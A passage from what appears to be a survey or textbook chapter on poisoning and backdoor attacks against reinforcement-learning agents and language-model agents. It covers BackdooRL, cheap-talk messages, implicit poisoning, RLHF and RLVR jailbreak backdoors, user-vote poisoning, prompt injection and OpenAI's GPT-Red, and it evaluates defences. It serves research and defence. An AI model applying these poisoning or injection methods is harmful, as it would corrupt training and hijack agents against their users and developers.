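| While the victim learns | Reward poisoning | The driver who speeds up during training |
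| After training | Observation attacks | Adversarial policies |

### An opponent's moves as the trigger

An attack can also start in one cell of this table and finish in another. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) describe a backdoor whose trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent instead of a patch on the screen. They chose this trigger because an attacker can drive a car in front of another car's camera but can't make a landmark disappear from the picture.

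Planting this backdoor takes full control of training. The attacker is a malicious developer who trains a policy for a user or offers one for download. The user can inspect the program for suspicious branches but can't interpret the network's weights, so the developer has to hide the rule "lose if triggered" in the weights. BackdooRL does this in three steps:

1. The developer trains a policy that loses as fast as possible. It holds the other player fixed and rewards the policy with $c - R$ at each step, where $R$ is the game's normal reward and $c$ is a negative constant that makes every extra step costly.
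2. It scripts a victim that plays to win until the opponent shows the trigger and then switches to the losing policy. It records many games, with the trigger in some of them.
3. It trains one network to imitate the recorded moves. The network never receives the script's signal that the trigger has occurred, so it has to recognise the trigger from its observations.

The network also has to remember the trigger after the opponent resumes normal play. Its memory fades within a few hundred steps, so the losing policy has to lose quickly. Standing still would often take too long. For example, in Run to Goal, where two robots face each other and race to opposite finish lines, a motionless four-legged robot blocks its opponent's path. In the humanoid version, the fast-losing policy lost in 54 steps on average, compared with 110 for an agent that did nothing.

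Wang and colleagues tested the backdoor in 1,000 games per environment, with a pause by the opponent as the trigger. The last column below counts a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1.

| Game | Victim's wins, without / with trigger | Losses, without / with trigger | Average score, without / with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 49.9% / 23.8% | 45.0% / 73.8% | 0.05 / −0.50 |
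| Run to Goal, humanoid | 47.1% / 9.9% | 52.2% / 20.8% | −0.05 / −0.11 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% / 17.0% | 50.1% / 83.0% | 0.00 / −0.66 |
| Sumo, humanoid | 28.1% / 10.9% | 29.7% / 34.4% | −0.02 / −0.24 |

The paper's main result is a fall of between 17 and 37 percentage points in the victim's win rate. The fall was largest in the humanoid race, but the victim also lost less often there because 69% of the games ended in a tie. In that race, the attack therefore achieved the goal of stopping the victim from winning but barely helped the attacker win.

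The pause alone probably doesn't explain these results, because a motionless opponent almost never beat the clean victims from 2019 in You Shall Not Pass or Sumo. Longer pauses worked better for the attacker but are easier to notice. In the four-legged race, the victim won 40.9% of games after a five-step pause and 5.0% after a 100-step pause.

The opponent's moves activate this backdoor but don't plant it. Chen and colleagues mention a supply-chain attack from 2025 in which the attacker also plants the backdoor through the environment. This attacker has only limited access to training and relies on legitimate interactions, using agents or parts of the environment that it supplies.

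### Searching for the losing move

The simplest defence is to train the victim further on normal games. After 200 passes over 1,000 such games, the triggered victim's win rate rose in three of the four environments. In the four-legged race, for example, it rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, but in the humanoid race it fell from 9.9% to 5.0%. Another 500 passes made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that because the trigger rarely appears in normal games, training on them strengthens the winning behaviour without erasing the losing one.

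A defender therefore has to find the trigger first. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which uses a trained searcher, reports win rates at least 3% better than those from further training on normal games. In 2026, Chen and colleagues compared that method with their own tree search, giving each method up to 1,000 games per attempt. The table shows how often each method found a trigger in Run to Goal.

| Search method | Four-legged | Humanoid |
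|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 58.6% | 3.0% |
| PolicyCleanse | 59.5% | 60.9% |
| Tree search | 94.6% | 99.7% |

In the four-legged race, a trained searcher did no better than random moves, so a detection rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for random moves. The tree search found no triggers in clean agents, which partly answers the worry that it would mistake ordinary weaknesses for backdoors. However, the 2019 attackers needed far more training to find such weaknesses than this search allowed.

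The tree search had a less clear advantage in undoing the damage. In the four-legged race, the triggered victim won 40.3% of games after retraining with PolicyCleanse and 31.3% with the tree search choosing its moves. In the humanoid race, it won 39.7% with PolicyCleanse and 53.3% with the tree search, compared with 47.0% for a clean agent. The clean agent had no planner, while the defended victim could simulate 2,000 steps before each replaced move, so some of the victim's wins may come from better play in general rather than from removing the backdoor.

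### Messages that affect only learning

The attacker studied by Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, has much less control than a malicious developer. It can only append a few numbers, the message, to what the victim observes. The message $m = f(s)$ depends on the state alone, and the function $f$ stays fixed for the victim's whole training. The message has no effect on what happens next or on the reward:

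$$P(s' \mid s, m, a) = P(s' \mid s, m', a), \qquad R(s, m, a) = R(s, m', a)$$

for any two messages $m$ and $m'$. The victim still sees the true state, so the message tells it nothing new. Lu and colleagues give the examples of an electronic billboard that appears in a driverless car's training data, tags on content that a recommender system learns from, and market orders placed far from the current price.

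A learner that keeps a table is immune to this attacker if its starting values are the same for every message. Because $f$ is fixed, the learner only sees state $s$ with the message $f(s)$, so it uses one entry per state. Two such learners whose attackers send different messages start with equal values, so they choose actions with equal probabilities, which lead to the same next states and rewards with the same probabilities. Both learners update only the entry for the current state and message, using the same rule, so their policies stay equal after every update. If the starting values differed between messages, the attacker could pick the messages with the worst ones.

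A neural network has no separate entries. An update for one state changes weights that the network also uses for other states, and the message influences how much. A small invented example with a linear learner shows the effect. State A is worth 1 and state B is worth −1. The learner estimates value as a weighted sum of three inputs: one that equals 1 only in A, one that equals 1 only in B, and the message. All weights start at 0, and each update is

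$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(\text{true value} - w^\top x)\,x$$

If the message is 3 in both states, an update in A raises the estimate for A to its correct value of 1, but also raises the estimate for B to 0.9. An update in B then lowers the estimate for B to its correct value of −1, but also lowers the estimate for A to −0.71. If the updates alternate, it takes 29 of them to bring both estimates within 0.1 of the correct values. If the message is 3 in A and −3 in B, it takes only two, because an update in A now moves the estimate for B in the right direction. In both cases the message gives the learner no new information, since the first two inputs already identify the state.

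The learner in this example eventually finds the best policy. Lu and colleagues prove that any learner guaranteed to find the best policy in every Markov decision process will still find it with the messages present, and will earn as much as it would without them. The attacker can only slow such a learner down. Neural-network agents generally have no such guarantee. The messages also leave the best achievable return unchanged, so any return the victim loses is due to a failure to learn, unlike in attacks that hide information the victim needs.

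### Training the attacker over whole lifetimes

To find harmful messages, the attacker has to know how they will affect a victim over thousands of updates. Calculating a gradient through all of those updates is usually impractical, so Lu and colleagues used evolution strategies, a method that needs only a score at the end. Let $\phi$ be the attacker's parameters. In each round, the procedure

1. makes $N$ slightly different attackers, $\phi + \sigma\epsilon_n$, where $\epsilon_n$ is random noise,
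2. trains a new victim from scratch alongside each one,
3. gives each attacker a score $J_n$, the negative of its victim's average reward over the whole training run,
4. moves $\phi$ towards the attackers that scored well, in the direction $\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_n J_n \epsilon_n$.

The score for an ally that helps the victim is the victim's average reward. In Cartpole, where the victim balances a pole on a cart, this took about 8.4 million complete training runs, which four graphics processors finished in two hours.

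The attacker never sees the victim's actions or weights, but it needs a simulator of the task and enough knowledge of the victim to create practice victims that learn in much the same way. In these experiments, all the practice and test victims learned with PPO.

Lu and colleagues tested the attacker on Cartpole, a swinging pendulum, a robot arm called Reacher and a simplified version of Breakout. Victims that received its messages learned far worse than those that received fixed random messages or only zeros, and victims with an ally learned faster. In Cartpole, the attacker could produce these effects by adding two numbers to the four that describe the state.

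To find out why, they split the victims' Cartpole experience into ten parts, from early to late in an episode, and calculated the update each part would cause. Updates from early and late steps opposed each other with the hostile messages but reinforced each other with the ally's, as happens with the messages of opposite sign in the linear example.

Another attacker learned alongside the victim, could change its messages during training, and trained directly against the victim's current policy. It had more freedom but did less harm because it didn't plan for how the victim would go on learning, and the victim eventually learned to ignore it.

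Lu and colleagues argue that the attack could work even if no developer would let a stranger append numbers to an agent's observations, because many agents already receive inputs they don't need. Cartpole can be solved with two of its four inputs, and altering the other two harmed the victim about as much as appending messages did.

### Steering the victim later

In another experiment, the attacker used training to prepare the victim for later control. It had two sets of parameters, one for messages during training and one for messages afterwards, and the outer loop improved them together. After training, the attacker received a goal unrelated to the victim's task, such as a random point for the robot arm to reach, and was scored on how well the victim pursued it. It had one attempt at each new victim and couldn't practise on that victim first.

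The attacker did nearly as well as an agent trained for the goal that moved the arm, cart or pendulum directly. To test whether the preparation mattered, Lu and colleagues let a new attacker practise on each of several victims that had already finished training with random messages. In Reacher, even this attacker couldn't reach the best possible score. In the pendulum task, prepared victims also responded more strongly to messages than unprepared ones did, and their responses varied so little that the attacker didn't need to practise on each victim.

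As a first defence, Lu and colleagues recommend that developers use their knowledge of the task to remove inputs that outsiders could control. This would be hard to automate, because the messages depend on the state and so look relevant. Developers can also defend against later steering by checking whether the inputs differ from those seen in training.

### Poisoning through a peer

The driver who speeds up during training is an example of implicit poisoning, a threat model from Mohammadi and colleagues. The attacker controls a peer, another agent that the victim learns alongside. The attacker wants the victim to adopt a target policy and the peer to depart as little as possible from its default behaviour.

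In the example, a matching game, the peer plays a or b, and the victim plays a, plays b or abstains. The victim earns 1 if it matches the peer, 0 if it plays the wrong letter, and $r$ if it abstains, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. The peer normally plays a, so the victim's best choice is a. The attacker wants the victim to abstain, and abstaining must beat playing either letter by a margin $\epsilon$.

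If the peer plays a with probability $q$, the victim earns $q$ on average by playing a and $1-q$ by playing b. Abstaining wins by the margin only if

$$r \ \ge\ \max(q,\ 1-q) + \epsilon$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $q = 0.5$, when the peer randomises evenly, so the attack is possible only if $r \ge 0.5 + \epsilon$. If $r$ is 0.4, for example, the peer cannot make abstaining the best choice. An attacker who can edit rewards could do so by raising $r$ to $1 + \epsilon$.

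When $r$ is above the threshold, the peer doesn't have to randomise evenly. With $r = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, it can still play action $a$ 75% of the time. Mohammadi and colleagues measure the cost by adding up the absolute changes in the peer's action probabilities, which gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 here. Their general lower bound on the cost is 0.1 in this game, which is correct but loose.

### Why feasibility is hard to decide

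In longer games, the peer's actions change both the victim's rewards and the states the victim reaches. These two effects multiply, so the attacker can't work out the best behaviour for each state separately. Mohammadi and colleagues show that the problem becomes easy if the peer can't influence which states come next and the target policy visits every state. In general, deciding whether any attack would work is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all such games.

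The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a game. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses with three items each, where every item is a variable such as $x$ or its opposite, not-$x$. Solving it means deciding whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true item.

The game draws a clause at random, and the peer picks one of its items. If the peer picks $x$, the target policy is for the victim to continue to a state where the peer sets the reward for $x$. A rational victim continues only if that reward is more than 1, because it could instead quit and receive the equivalent of 1. If the peer picks not-$x$, the target policy is for the victim to quit for a reward of 0, which a rational victim does only if the reward for $x$ is less than 0. The peer has one policy for the state where it sets this reward, so it can't make the reward high for some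 clauses and low for others. It can therefore force the target policy only if it never picks $x$ for one clause and not-$x$ for another, and picks that meet this condition solve the puzzle.

This result concerns the hardest games, so an attacker may still find a good attack in a particular game. Mohammadi and colleagues found such attacks in a nine-state navigation task and in a warehouse task where the attacker controlled customer demand. When the victim was less exact in choosing its best policy, or the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time, the attack had a higher cost or the search failed to find one.

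They also trained neural-network peers in a game called Push, where the victim gets more reward the closer it is to a goal. The target policy kept the victim some distance from the goal. In the two-dimensional version, the peer could exploit the victim's penalty for coming near the peer. The researchers trained five new victims against each finished peer, and with suitable settings these victims stayed about as far from the goal as the target policy required.

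### What each attacker needs

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What it must know about the learner | When testers measure success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdooRL | The whole training run, then an opponent | Everything, since it builds the policy | After training, with and without the trigger |
| Cheap talk, harming | A few inputs during training | How it learns, well enough to train practice victims | Throughout training |
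| Cheap talk, steering | The same inputs during and after training | The same | After training, by the attacker's goal |
| Implicit poisoning | A peer during training | Its rewards, and that it learns a nearly best response | After training, with the hostile peer still present |

Harmful cheap-talk messages work because a neural network learns imperfectly, whereas implicit poisoning through a hostile peer works because the victim learns well. A perfect learner would lose nothing to the messages. In the matching game, the victim is right to abstain while the peer randomises, and it loses reward only when the peer returns to always playing a and the victim, now frozen, earns 0.8 instead of 1. A test that stops while the hostile peer is still present would show that the victim had adopted the target policy, but not how much reward it would lose later.

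### Freezing and retraining

Freezing a cleanly trained victim protects it from implicit poisoning, although the attacker can still play against it as an ordinary opponent. If the victim has already learned to abstain, freezing makes the damage permanent. Further learning with a normal peer would let it discover that action *a* earns more, provided it still tries *a* occasionally. With BackdooRL, the user may receive an already frozen policy, in which case freezing has no effect. Freezing a victim of harmful messages stops the interference but keeps whatever poor policy it has reached. The steering attack was designed for victims that have finished learning.

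Whether retraining helps depends on what the attacker still controls. A user who retrains a BackdooRL victim from scratch removes the backdoor, as long as the developer who planted it has no part in the new run, but must do the training that a ready-made policy was meant to avoid. If the same harmful messages stay in a victim's inputs, retraining produces the kind of victim the attacker practised on, so the victim's developer has to remove the messages first. Retraining alongside the same hostile peer teaches the victim to abstain again, and the better it learns, the more reliably it abstains.

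## The same attacks on language-model agents (from 2023)

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, the networks behind chatbots and behind agents that browse the web, read email and write code. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It fits the usual learning loop as follows.

| Part of the loop | In a language-model agent |
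|---|---|
| State | The conversation, plus files, inboxes and web pages the agent may not have opened |
| Observation | The text the agent has received so far, including what its tools return |
| Action | The next token, or a whole tool call such as sending an email |
| Reward | A score from a reward model or an automatic checker |

Threat models for reinforcement learning fit language-model agents only loosely, because reinforcement learning is the last stage of their training. The model first learns to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining) and then to imitate example answers (supervised tuning). An attacker can poison those stages too, and a weakness in the finished model may come from any of the three. A deployed model also usually receives no reward, so testers can't measure a fall in return. They need a separate judge, often another language model, to decide whether an attack succeeded.

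### Poisoned human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer $x^+$ above the rejected answer $x^-$ by reducing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p, x^+) - r(p, x^-)\big)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns the difference between scores into a probability. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. A poisoner who swaps the two labels pushes the scores in the wrong direction without ever editing a reward.

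In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) used swapped labels to plant a backdoor. Their attacker is a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. The attacker wants a model that refuses harmful requests unless the word is present.

The attack targeted Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 conversations, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy from 73.3% to 42.5% when the secret word was present. Its accuracy without the word stayed at about 74%.

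The language model was harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared in models of both sizes only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, although 3% was enough if training made a second pass over the data or the attacker kept to one harmful topic. Answers to clean prompts stayed as harmless as before. Rando and Tramèr measured harm with a reward model trained on clean data, so they report a drop in average score, not a success rate. They concede that 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. They also assume that nobody checks the labels and that developers use the same prompts in both stages of training.

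An attacker can make each swap more effective by choosing carefully which labels to swap. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attack that teaches a model to write longer answers. The attack finds comparisons in which annotators preferred the shorter answer, drops those whose reversal would most disturb a clean reward model, and swaps the labels on those whose two answers differ most. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats the choice of labels as an optimisation problem, much like the search for the smallest effective changes to rewards. Given one poisoned dataset, its method can find another that teaches the same reward function with fewer swaps.

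An attacker who can only add new comparisons may need many of them, according to earlier theory cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. Proofs in this area tend to assume linear or log-linear models, and *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) leaves open whether its attacks are feasible for more general models.

### Votes from ordinary users

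Some developers also retrain their models with users' votes on answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with only a user's access. The attacker chooses the prompt and the vote but can't write the model's answer, so they word the prompt to make the model give a false answer about half the time, and upvote the false answers.

A simple case with two possible answers shows why the attack works best when the model gives the false answer half the time. If the model gives the false answer with probability $p$, the attacker can upvote it with probability $p$, and each upvote changes the model's preference in proportion to $1-p$. The expected effect is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$.

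In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. It chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. These figures are an upper bound because the attacker wrote the poisoned examples directly. Hillel and colleagues report that an ordinary user's votes can also plant invented facts, insecure code and false financial news.

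They trained with KTO and DPO, which adjust the language model directly from feedback without a separate reward model. Their results therefore don't contradict Rando and Tramèr, who found that poisoning the reward model often failed to poison the language model.

### Automatic checkers

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. The checker is hard to fool about the answer itself, but it ignores everything else in the text. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$ the advantage

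$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped to solve the problem.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, exploit this without altering the checker. Each poisoned prompt combines a checkable problem with a harmful request, and is designed so that a model that refuses the request also leaves the problem unsolved. A refusal therefore earns no reward, while an answer that complies and solves the problem earns the full reward.

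Suppose one of eight sampled answers complies and earns 1, and the other seven refuse and earn 0. The compliant answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each refusal has −0.38, so training strongly reinforces the rare harmful answer. If all eight refused, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Guo and colleagues therefore picked prompts on which other models' results varied most.

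They added 200 such prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems and tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave harmful answers in 60.5% to 76.3% of cases, compared with 10.7% to 25.8% for models trained on clean data. According to the paper's abstract, the trigger worsens safety by 73% on average. In the detailed results, harmful answers average 69% for the poisoned models and 15% for the clean ones.

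Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger is easier to detect because it is a long instruction instead of a single word. Even in an unpoisoned model, the trigger raised the attack's success rate on one set of harmful requests from 2% to 18%, so only the further rise to 59% in the poisoned model is due to the backdoor.

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) poison the answers instead of the prompts. In their setting, several computers train models together and exchange the answers the models generate. A malicious participant submits answers that are correct but also contain a planted phrase, a false equation or a call to the attacker's code. Because these answers earn full reward, the other models learn the planted material along with the solution.

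Two defences stopped these attacks. One checks whether an answer is probable under the shared model, and the other uses a language model to judge the answer. Neither stopped an attack that trained the models to write needlessly long answers, because a long correct answer looks much the same whether or not an attacker wrote it.

| Attack | Victim's parameters | Poisoned share | Attack success | Clean performance |
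|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 7 and 13 billion | About 5% of comparisons | Backdoor appears (no rate given) | Harmlessness preserved |
| Hillel and colleagues, direct access | 7 billion | 10% of examples | 93% to 97% | 63.2% before, 62.9% after |
| Blagoev and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 25% of answers | Nearly 100% (phrase), about 90% (equation), over 50% (code) | Poisoned answers still earn full reward |
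| Guo and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | 1.5% to 2.5% of prompts | 60.5% to 76.3% | Task scores within 1.5 points of clean training |

The shares in the table measure different things, so a smaller one doesn't mean a more efficient attack. It is unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned records matters more. Rando and Tramèr got a weaker backdoor from two passes at 3% than from one pass at 5%, which suggests that the share matters. Guo and colleagues found that 200 prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes. If that holds at larger scales, a bigger dataset gives no protection. The results may differ because Guo and colleagues selected their prompts for effectiveness, while most of Rando and Tramèr's were random.

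### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, web page or file, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call this the indirect form in *GPT-Red*. In the direct form, the user tries to override the service developer's instructions with their own message.

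Like an observation attack, a prompt injection changes what a trained victim sees without changing its weights. But the planted email really is in the inbox, just as an opponent's car really is at the crossing, so a filter that tries to recover the true observation would leave the email in place. The main practical objection to the Atari attacks was that the attacker had to break into the victim's software. Prompt injection doesn't require this, because anybody can send an email or publish a web page.

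A limit on the size of the change makes little sense for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction and rewriting a whole page may leave its meaning intact. If the attacker writes a new email, there is no original to compare it with. The budget has to limit instead which text the attacker may write, its length, and the number of attempts.

Obeying planted instructions is a flaw in the victim as long as the facts the user asked for are still available, because a good agent could ignore the instructions and finish the task.

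### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a language model it had trained to attack other language models. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it used for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company had already used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against its browser agent.

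GPT-Red may alter a single tool response or a limited set of files. It can't touch privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that it is to alter. In self-play, each round of training

1. picks a task, a defending model, a place for the attack and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside server,
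2. lets the attacker try out attacks on the defender and revise them,
3. checks the final attack and gives the attacker no reward if it breaks the rules,
4. runs the defender with the attack in place,
5. rewards the attacker if it reached its goal, and the defender if it resisted and finished the task.

Programs and language models check that each attack follows certain rules. For example, the attack may have to match the format of the tool it imitates or stay under a certain length. An attacker that replaces an image in a search result must leave the facts the user needs, so that the task remains solvable. Without such rules, the attacker could earn reward by editing things that no real outsider controls.

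Wallace and colleagues call the attacker's access black-box because the attacker queries the defender without seeing its weights. But the attacker often receives the defender's token probabilities, and sometimes the full record of what the defender did. A real outsider would rarely have either. By a stricter definition this is grey-box access, since the probabilities can show how close a failed attack came to working.

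An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow type of attack. Training against many defenders forced it to look for the weakness of each, and attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the others.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a copy of a 2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the victim. The company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Part of that gap may be due to access to the victim. An ordinary GPT-5.5 model that wrote one attack without querying the victim did about as well as the humans, and it did much better once it could query. Wallace and colleagues warn that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

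GPT-Red also attacked a working agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, on attacks that GPT-Red had written. These are the company's own measurements.

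| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | The model fails on 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red, in the copied competition | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | The model resists 95.9% (GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%) |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a task area kept out of training | The model resists between just over 50% and 89% |
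| Human attacks from the competition | The model resists all of them |

The gain over GPT-5.1 is large, but the failure rate depends heavily on the test. The human attacks are a fixed set, so the perfect score is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 would resist people who could adapt to it. In the copied competition, GPT-Red queried GPT-5.6 and revised its attacks. But it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Retraining GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

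### Adaptive tests by other researchers

Many developers test their defences only on a fixed list of known injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapted to the defences, including people and language models, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known ones. Its first author, Milad Nasr, later worked on GPT-Red, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with adaptive attacks, in which a language model improves each injection within a small number of queries. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, stopped every attack on the fixed list, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against it. Some defences gave real protection, especially those that restrict the system around the model instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack.

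*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with an attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it was the only defence that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The attacks were not a random sample, which would have put the true leak rate below about 0.02% at 95% confidence, so a new strategy might still work. A filter on answers also can't stop an agent from deleting a file or sending money.

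At least one defence has held up in an adaptive test. *PromptArmor* (2025) tests its filter for injected text with an automated attacker that optimises its attacks once against an undefended agent and once against the defended one. The attack success rate stayed low in both cases. This is weaker evidence than an independent test because the paper evaluates its own defence.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) re-tests another defence, Progent, by running the same tasks with a standard attack and no defence, the standard attack and the defence, and an adaptive attack and the defence. The first two runs measure the protection against known attacks, and the third shows how much of it an adaptive attacker can remove. The adaptive attack targets the one part of Progent that depends on a language model. The re-test used a much smaller model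 for that part instead of GPT-4o, so a failure here wouldn't necessarily carry over to the original system.

### Comparing success rates fairly

The number of attempts can change a result completely. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

If $q$ is 4%, that chance is 34% after ten attempts and 87% after 50. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a case as broken if any attempt works, but in the test of GPT-5.6 they average over attempts. A single attempt by GPT-Red may also include many practice queries, which a report should count separately.

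The attacker's access to the defender matters as much. In the tests of *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that checks why an agent is about to use a tool, the attacker receives a description of the defence and learns which of the agent's tool calls it blocked. An attacker who sends one email and never sees a reply knows far less and would probably succeed less often.

Testers also need to say what harm they counted, because a benchmark could count repeating a planted sentence, preparing a payment or actually sending one as a successful attack. The vending-machine test is persuasive because prices and orders changed in a working system. Many of GPT-Red's other goals involved simulated private data. Those tests show that the agent would carry out the action, but not that the action would get past a real service's other safeguards.

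The last figure is how much useful work the defence prevents. An agent that refuses every request can't be hijacked, but it is useless. Suppose an undefended agent completes 80 of 100 ordinary tasks. One defence blocks every attack but cuts this to 40, and another lets 2% of attacks through and leaves it at 78. The first looks better if testers measure only attack success, so they should also count completed tasks, both with and without an attack. The count under attack matters because a defence that stops the agent at the first suspicious email prevents the theft but also lets anyone who can send an email halt the agent's work. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it tested for needless refusals.
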